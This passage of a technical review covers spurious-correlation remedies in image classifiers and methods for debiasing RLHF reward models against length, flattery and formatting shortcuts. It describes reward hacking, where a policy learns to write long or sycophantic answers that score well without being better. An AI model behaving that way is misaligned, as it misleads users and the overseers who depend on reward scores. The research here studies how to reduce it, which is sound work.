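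Holstege and colleagues prove what effect this has in a model like the one Puli and colleagues use. In their simulations, the spurious feature agrees with the target in 90% of training examples and is five times as large as the real one. For these values, their formula for large samples gives the real feature a weight of 0.97 and the spurious feature 0.004. After allowing for its larger scale, the spurious feature has about a fiftieth of the real feature's influence.

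On Waterbirds, whitening raised the worst-group accuracy of a refitted last layer by 13.5 points. It also helped significantly on CelebA, but not on MultiNLI. Holstege and colleagues used a validation set with the same correlation as the training set and chose the settings by accuracy averaged over the classes, whereas many methods in this literature use a balanced validation set.

Standardisation, which rescales each number in the representation separately, scored 23.6 points lower than whitening on Waterbirds and about 10 points lower than doing nothing. If each number represented either the bird or the background, this rescaling should have removed most of the difference in scale. The result suggests that the two features are spread over many correlated numbers but still differ in direction. A linear classifier can then tell them apart even though the representation has no separate z_p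 and z_n.

Combining whitening with DFR did better than DFR alone on Waterbirds, but made no significant difference on CelebA or MultiNLI. The Waterbirds validation set used here has only 13 waterbirds on land, so each balanced sample contains at most 52 images, which may leave more room for improvement than usual.

The method assumes that the nuisance varies more than the real feature. Holstege and colleagues suggest that this assumption fails on MultiNLI, where negation words may not be a simple feature and may be needed to judge some sentences. Removing the nuisance's advantage of scale also doesn't help if the nuisance is the better predictor, as colour is in Coloured MNIST.

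### The effect of pretraining

Much of DFR's success on Waterbirds comes from features that the network had before it was trained on the dataset. Kirichenko and colleagues compared three ways of obtaining the features, all followed by refitting on the balanced validation set:

| Pretrained on ImageNet | Trained on the dataset | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 92.9% | 88.3% |
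| yes | no | 88.7% | 73.1% |
| no | yes | 53.9% | 85.0% |

The 4,795 training images in Waterbirds are too few to teach a network from scratch what birds look like. CelebA has 34 times as many images, and training on them matters more than pretraining. CelebA is therefore better evidence for the claim that ordinary training learns the real feature despite the correlation.

Izmailov and colleagues found that stronger pretraining helps further. ConvNext Large, an image network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, reached 94% on Waterbirds with only its last layer fitted to that dataset. The best version, whose earlier layers were also trained on Waterbirds, reached 97.2%. The larger ImageNet includes many of the same bird species as classes, so they advise against using Waterbirds as the main measure of how well a method learns features.

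Izmailov and colleagues compared 78 networks on Waterbirds and found that those with higher average accuracy before refitting generally had higher worst-group accuracy afterwards. The same was true on CelebA and the satellite images, but not on chest X-rays, where refitting often brought little improvement. They take this to mean that the original last layer already weighted the X-ray features well.

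Better pretraining does not stop a last layer from using the nuisance. Holstege and colleagues repeated their experiments with two newer networks, the image model DINO ViT-B/16 and the language model DeBERTa-v3. DeBERTa had much higher worst-group accuracy on MultiNLI than the older BERT. But whitening still improved DINO's results on Waterbirds, so an ordinary last layer was giving the background too much weight. Both networks date from 2021 and are small by current standards, but *Escaping the SpuriVerse* describes cases where spurious correlations still cause errors in large vision-language models.

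## Reward models that separate quality from length and flattery

Spurious correlations also affect the training of chatbots. After a language model has learned from example answers, people compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its answers score higher with the reward model. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If the reward model gives high scores to long or flattering answers, the policy learns to write them.

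### The preference loss and its shortcuts

The input x is a prompt together with one answer, and the reward model turns it into a single number, r(x). Most reward models use the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It sets the probability that a rater prefers answer a to answer b at

P(a over b) = σ(r(x_a) − r(x_b)), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

The predicted probability that a rater prefers an answer is 50% when both answers score equally and 88% when that answer leads by 2. Training minimises the average of −log σ(r(x_w) − r(x_l)), where x_w is the answer the rater preferred and x_l is the one they rejected. This is the usual cross-entropy loss with the rater's choice as the target, so a reward model can learn shortcuts like any other classifier.

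Length is one shortcut a reward model can learn. *ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) trained reward models on OpenAssistant, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote and ranked. The preferred answer is the longer one in 66% of the test pairs, so always picking the longer answer is right 66% of the time. The plain reward model was right 70.1% of the time. Its accuracy was 86.8% when the preferred answer was longer and 39.3%, worse than guessing, when it was shorter.

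*Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2025) lists sycophancy among the known failures of reward models. A sycophantic reward model gives high scores to answers that agree with the user's stated view, whether or not that view is correct.

A spurious correlation does more damage in a reward model than in an image classifier. An image classifier is shown a cow in the snow only when someone happens to photograph one, but reinforcement learning steers the policy towards whatever answers score highly, including long answers that are no better. Exploiting the reward model in this way is called reward hacking. The usual safeguard is to subtract a penalty from the reward, equal to β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the policy and the model it started from. Chen and colleagues found that a large β prevents excessive length but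 also keeps the policy so close to the original model that its answers improve less.

### One output for length and one for quality

ODIN changes the reward model instead. An ordinary reward model has one linear layer, or head, that turns the last representation into a score. ODIN has two, with weights W_Q and W_L, and their outputs r_Q and r_L add up to the full reward. The loss has three parts:

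- the Bradley-Terry loss on r_Q + r_L
- |ρ(r_Q, length)| − ρ(r_L, length), where ρ is the correlation across a training batch
- |W_Q · W_L|, which is zero when the two sets of weights are at right angles

The middle term pushes everything that rises with length into r_L and leaves r_Q uncorrelated with length. Setting W_Q to zero would also satisfy the last two terms, so Chen and colleagues fix the size of both sets of weights. After training, they discard r_L and use only r_Q to reward the policy. Nobody has to label length by hand, because a program can count the tokens (the word pieces that a language model reads and writes).

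| Test pairs | Plain reward model | ODIN, r_Q only |
|---|---|---|
| All | 70.1% | 69.2% |
| Preferred answer longer | 86.8% | 82.4% |
| Preferred answer shorter | 39.3% | 45.4% |

The rank correlation between reward and length fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy dropped by less than one point. Chen and colleagues describe the correlation as almost eliminated, but the lower rows show that much of the preference for longer answers remains. By these figures, the plain model scores the longer answer higher in about 78% of pairs and ODIN in about 73%, which is still more often than the raters' 66%. Both results can be true because the correlation compares answers to many different prompts, while a preference compares two answers to the same prompt.

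The policies trained with the reward models are better evidence for the method. Chen and colleagues trained Vicuna-7B, a language model from 2023, against both reward models with two reinforcement learning algorithms, and had GPT-4 compare the policies' answers to 300 prompts with the original model's. Because GPT-4 also favours long answers, the researchers compared policies whose answers had similar average lengths. At average lengths of 210 tokens or more, ODIN's best policies scored higher than the plain reward model's best, even though the researchers had tuned the plain model's policies more and added length penalties. Eight students who compared answers of similar length also preferred ODIN's.

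### A split autoencoder for text

ODIN removes only the linear correlation between the reward and one number, the response length. Ng and colleagues wanted to remove any named nuisance from the representation and prove that nothing else is lost. Their method, CARD, splits the representation into z_p and z_n, as UAI and DSF do, but it requires a nuisance annotation n for each text, such as whether the answer contains a flattering phrase. It works in four steps.

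1. An encoder built on BERT turns a prompt and answer into z_p and z_n, each with some random noise.
2. A decoder built on GPT-2 reconstructs the text from both parts.
3. After this autoencoder has been trained, its encoder computes z_p for both answers in each pair, and z_n is discarded.
4. A small network learns to turn z_p into a reward, using the Bradley-Terry loss.

The autoencoder minimises

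−E[log p(x|z_p,z_n)] + β KL(q(z_p,z_n|x) ‖ p(z_p,z_n|n)) + λ HSIC(z_p,n)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The KL term compares the encoder's output with a learned distribution, p(z_p,z_n|n), which Ng and colleagues let vary with n for z_n but not for z_p. Encoding information about flattery in z_p therefore increases the KL term more than encoding it in z_n, because flattering and neutral answers must share one distribution in z_p but can have separate ones in z_n. The last term penalises any remaining dependence between z_p and the annotation, using the kernel measure that DSF-H applies to z_p and z_n. In theory the first two terms are enough with unlimited data, but Ng and colleagues found that the third helps with limited data. They set β to 0.1 and λ to 3.

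### What the first theorem guarantees

Ng and colleagues assume that an invertible function generates each text from a set of underlying factors. Let c be the factors that are independent of n, and s the factors that depend on it. Their first theorem states that z_p is an invertible recoding of c, so it holds everything in c and nothing from s. The main assumption is that the probability of every event involving s differs between at least two values of n.

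1. The model makes z_p independent of n, so any event defined by z_p, such as its first number being above 1, has the same probability for every value of n.
2. If z_p depended on s, one of these events would involve s, and by the assumption its probability would change with n. This contradicts step 1.
3. So z_p depends only on c. It has as many dimensions as c, and the whole representation is an invertible recoding of all the factors, so z_p must contain all of c.

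The assumption cannot hold as stated when n has only two values, although Ng and colleagues write that two are enough. Suppose s is a single number that follows a bell curve centered on +1 in flattering answers and on −1 in the others. The event that s lies between −1 and +1 involves s, but it is equally likely in both kinds of answer. With any two distributions, one can build such an event by combining a region that is more common under the first with one that is more common under the second. The proof needs the assumption only for events that a continuous encoder can define, so a weaker assumption might repair the proof.

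The method recovered c fairly well in synthetic data with two values of n. Ng and colleagues predicted the true factors from z_p and vice versa, and the average R² was 0.83 out of a possible 1.

### Flattery and shoe reviews

To test CARD on flattery, Ng and colleagues used questions with a known correct answer, which was always the preferred one. Each prompt also included the user's hesitant opinion, which was sometimes wrong. They added the phrase "Yes, you are right." to 80% of the preferred answers where the user was right, and to 20% of the rejected answers where the user was wrong. Across the test sets, they varied these proportions so that the phrase predicted correctness less and less reliably.

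The other test uses Amazon reviews of shoes. The prompt asks whether a review is positive or negative, and the preferred answer is the correct one. In training, the positive reviews mention colour and the negative ones mention size. The test sets range from this pattern to its exact reverse. The table shows each reward model's accuracy on its worst test set. CRM is an earlier method that uses a maximum mean discrepancy penalty.

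| Reward model | Flattery | Shoe reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| CRM | 0.54 | 0.34 |
| Random scores | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| CARD | 0.63 | 0.60 |

CARD is the only method clearly above chance in both columns, but its accuracy is low. On flattery, its accuracy stayed within 0.05 of that of a reward model trained on answers without the planted phrase. On the test set where CARD scored 0.63, that model was therefore right at most about 68% of the time. The networks are probably too small to have learned many of the answers. BERT and GPT-2 date from 2018 and 2019, and the plain reward model also uses BERT's output.

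Ng and colleagues also trained reward models on each half of the representation for the shoe reviews. Worst-case accuracy was 0.60 with z_p, 0.53 with z_n and 0.55 with both. The reward model that uses both halves discards nothing, yet it is 24 points more accurate than the plain one. Only 5 points of CARD's 29-point gain therefore come from dropping z_n, and most of the rest must come from replacing BERT's output with the autoencoder's representation. If z_n contained only whether a review mentions colour or size, a reward model trained on it would get almost everything wrong when the pattern is reversed. Its accuracy of 0.53 suggests that the separation is incomplete and that z_n also holds part of the sentiment.

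The researchers did not train a policy against CARD's rewards. Their experiments show that its scores remain reliable under a shift the researchers designed, but not whether they would remain reliable during reinforcement learning, which rewards a policy for exploiting weaknesses in the scores.

### Real virtues that go with the nuisance

By definition, c contains only factors independent of n. A thorough answer is usually longer than a superficial one, so if n is length, thoroughness depends on n and belongs to s. A perfect version of CARD would therefore discard thoroughness, even though raters may well want it. At most, z_p could keep how thorough an answer is for its length.

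The objection applies to Ng and colleagues' flattery test. If the user is right in half of the prompts, the planted phrase appears in 40% of correct answers and 10% of incorrect ones. Correctness is then not independent of the phrase, so the theorem does not guarantee that z_p will keep information about correctness. In the shoe reviews, sentiment and concept are even more strongly associated. CARD does improve results on both tests, but its theorem does not explain why.

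The same problem arose with chest X-rays, where the remedy was to reweight the training data first. If Ng and colleagues gave more weight to correct answers without the phrase and incorrect answers with it, correctness would become independent of n and could stay in z_p. CARD has no such step. For length, Zhao and Gordon's bound implies that, without reweighting, a reward model whose choices were independent of which answer is longer could be right on at most 84% of the OpenAssistant pairs.

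### Raters with different biases

Ng and colleagues' second theorem uses several raters instead of nuisance annotations. Each rater's reward is a weighted sum of some of the underlying factors, plus noise. If one rater rewards correctness, clarity and length, and another rewards correctness, clarity and flattery, the shared factors are correctness and clarity. According to the theorem, a model can recover the shared factors, up to an invertible recoding, if the raters' weights and the texts are varied enough.

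The proof depends on using as few factors as possible for each rater. A model could recode length and flattery as their sum and difference without losing information, but the rater who rewards only length would then need both new numbers instead of one. Limiting how many numbers each rater's reward may use rules out this recoding. The theorem assumes the correct limits are known. It also requires at least as many different weightings as there are factors, so the two raters in the example would not be enough.

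The shared factors are the wanted ones if two further conditions hold: every rater uses every factor in c, and no spurious factor influences all the raters. A single rater who never checks facts would therefore remove correctness from the shared set. If all the raters favour long answers, length stays in the set, and Ng and colleagues acknowledge that it would be indistinguishable from a desirable quality. This is a serious limitation because human raters commonly prefer longer answers.

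The theorem is consistent with Lin and colleagues' impossibility result, which concerns inputs and targets pooled without a record of their source. Here the data include who made each judgement, and the conditions define a virtue as something that every rater rewards. Pooling the judgements would remove the evidence of what every rater rewards. Ng and colleagues tested only the version with nuisance annotations, so there is no experimental evidence for this version.

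### An information penalty on named biases

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, published in December, keep the usual reward model and add a penalty for each named bias. Their method, DIR, subtracts the representation of the rejected answer from that of the preferred one, which gives a difference h for each pair. The annotation n records, for example, whether the preferred answer is the longer one. A small classifier q learns to predict n from h, and the reward model minimises the Bradley-Terry loss plus λ times

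(1/B) Σᵢ log q(nᵢ|hᵢ) − (1/B²) Σᵢ Σⱼ log q(nⱼ|hᵢ)

where B is the number of pairs in the batch. The expression measures how much better q predicts a pair's own annotation than one drawn at random from the batch. If q is accurate, this is an upper bound on the mutual information between h and n. If q has learned nothing and always answers 50%, the expression is zero whatever h contains. DIR therefore shares the weakness of adversarial methods, although it updates q before each step of the reward model.

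Because the preferred answer always comes first in the subtraction, h can be independent of n even if raters usually prefer longer answers. Li and colleagues do not discuss this useful property. The penalty requires the reward model to be equally accurate and equally confident whether the better answer is longer or shorter. This is Veitch and colleagues' condition of independence among examples with the same target. Unlike CARD's condition, it allows the reward to depend on thoroughness, and a perfect reward model would satisfy it.

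Li and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as a reward model and tested it on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies the style of good and bad answers. The correlation between score and length fell modestly, from 0.533 for the plain model to 0.468, the lowest of the methods compared. Preferred answers in the training data were shorter on average than rejected ones (623 tokens against 707, including the prompt), so the plain model's correlation cannot come simply from preferred answers being longer. One possible source is the starting network, which had already been through preference training.

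DIR did better on other biases. To test flattery, Li and colleagues added "Yes, you are right." to 80% of training examples, and to the preferred answer in 70% of those. When they then added it only to rejected answers, the plain reward model was right 79.7% of the time and DIR 86.2%. InfoRM, an information bottleneck that doesn't need the phrase to be annotated, reached 84.0%. In a test of formatting, mislabelled pairs that favoured bold text made up just 0.7% of the training data, yet the plain model scored bold versions of an answer higher 89.0% of the time, compared with 51.2% for DIR.

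Li and colleagues also trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by reinforcement learning with DIR, which raised its average accuracy on nine benchmarks from 62.8% to 66.2%. Training with a widely used open reward model raised it to 63.3%. About three-quarters of DIR's gain over the starting model came from one set of trivia questions. On a benchmark of open-ended requests, the DIR-trained model's answers were shorter than the starting model's (679 tokens against 754), and another language model judged them better in 54.3% of comparisons.

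### How strong the penalty should be

Li and colleagues varied λ from 0.1 to 10. At 0.1 the reward model behaved much like a plain one. At 10 the correlation with length was lowest, but accuracy on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, dropped significantly, which they describe as over-correction. They chose λ = 1, where RewardBench accuracy was highest.

Their RM-Bench figures complicate this account. The better answer is longer and more elaborately formatted in the benchmark's Easy pairs and plainer in its Hard pairs.

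| λ | Easy | Hard | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.9% | 47.9% | 69.4% |
| 10 | 74.9% | 64.4% | 70.2% |

The stronger penalty lowers accuracy by 14 points on Easy pairs, where the better answer is also the more elaborate one, and raises it by 16.5 points on Hard pairs, where the worse answer is more elaborate. A reward model that ignored style would be equally accurate on both, and λ = 10 comes much closer to this. Whether a strong penalty lowers accuracy on a test therefore depends partly on how many of its pairs are like the Easy ones. A researcher who chooses λ on a test set with the usual correlation between elaborate style and quality will tend to choose too small a value, as happened with IRM on Coloured MNIST.

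Penalising two biases at once can also work less well than penalising one. When 40% of the training examples contained the phrase, a penalty on flattery alone raised accuracy on the hostile test from 82.6% to 88.6%. Adding a length penalty reduced it to 84.4%.

### Fixing a few neurons after training

DIR requires training a new reward model for each list of biases. CIRM, the method introduced in *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, April 2026), changes an existing reward model while it is in use. It covers five features of style (length, number of paragraphs, words shared with the prompt, exclamation marks and bold text) but not flattery.

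1. Run 500 answers through the reward model, and record each neuron's activation along with the five features.
2. For each feature, find the neurons whose activations have the strongest positive and negative rank correlation with it.
3. When scoring new answers, hold these neurons at their median activations.

The intervention is meant to score two answers as if they did not differ in these features. It affects 1.7% of the neurons in GRM, a reward model with 2 billion parameters, and 0.085% in FsfairX, which has 7 billion. Most of these neurons are in early layers, which suggests that the networks compute these features before much of the meaning.

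The table compares CIRM with a simple length penalty, which subtracts 0.001 from the score for each character. The middle columns split RewardBench by which answer is longer.

| Reward model | Preferred longer | Preferred shorter | RM-Bench Easy | RM-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRM | 89.9% | 89.3% | 86.7% | 45.7% |
| GRM, length penalty | 88.1% | 91.0% | 84.0% | 51.3% |
| GRM, CIRM | 90.2% | 89.4% | 86.2% | 47.6% |
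| FsfairX | 95.1% | 77.9% | 88.4% | 49.8% |
| FsfairX, length penalty | 93.5% | 85.1% | 82.4% | 59.6% |
| FsfairX, CIRM | 95.3% | 78.0% | 89.0% | 49.0% |

Shinoda and colleagues emphasise that CIRM avoids the length penalty's trade-off between pairs where the longer answer is preferred and pairs where the shorter one is. For FsfairX, this is mainly because CIRM changes very little. The 17-point gap between the two kinds of pair remains, while the simple length penalty halves it.

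They also used the reward models to rank answers and trained policies on the rankings with direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reinforcement learning stage. A language model then compared the policies' answers with GPT-4 Turbo's, giving win rates with and without a correction for length. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct, CIRM raised the corrected win rate from 37.5% to 41.9% with GRM and from 37.8% to 39.5% with FsfairX. The length penalty raised it further, to 44.5% with GRM and 44.0% with FsfairX, but lowered the uncorrected win rate, which CIRM raised. The gain from CIRM with FsfairX is hard to attribute to less length bias, because the share of rankings that favoured the longer answer stayed at 63%.

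Holding a neuron at its median also removes everything else the neuron encodes. If a neuron responds to both length and thoroughness, CIRM discards both. The objection to CARD therefore applies to CIRM too, even though CIRM works on single neurons.

### Sparse factors without annotations

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) model the reward as a sum of products θ_k Φ_k, where θ_k is the strength of factor k in an answer and Φ_k is that factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. Neither can be negative, and training pushes most of these values towards zero. The authors expect this to leave a few meaningful factors and remove the spurious ones. The method uses neither nuisance annotations nor a record of the raters.

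On RM-Bench's Hard pairs, the correlation between score and length was 0.123, compared with 0.488 for a plain reward model. Two experts compared 50 pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair from a policy trained with the method and the other from its starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. On average, they preferred the trained policy's answer in 51% of pairs and the starting model's in 31%.

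The benchmark gains that Duan and colleagues report are too large. They give average improvements of 12.2 and 6.6 points for two policies, but their averages for the starting models match those of Li and colleagues, which include a ninth, much harder benchmark. The new policies' averages leave that benchmark out. On the eight benchmarks that both sets of averages include, the gains are 7.5 and 0.2 points.

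The low correlation with length is a good result for a method that does not measure length, but it depends on an assumption about which features are spurious. If raters consistently favour longer answers, a single length factor explains many of their choices, and a preference for few factors gives no reason to remove it.
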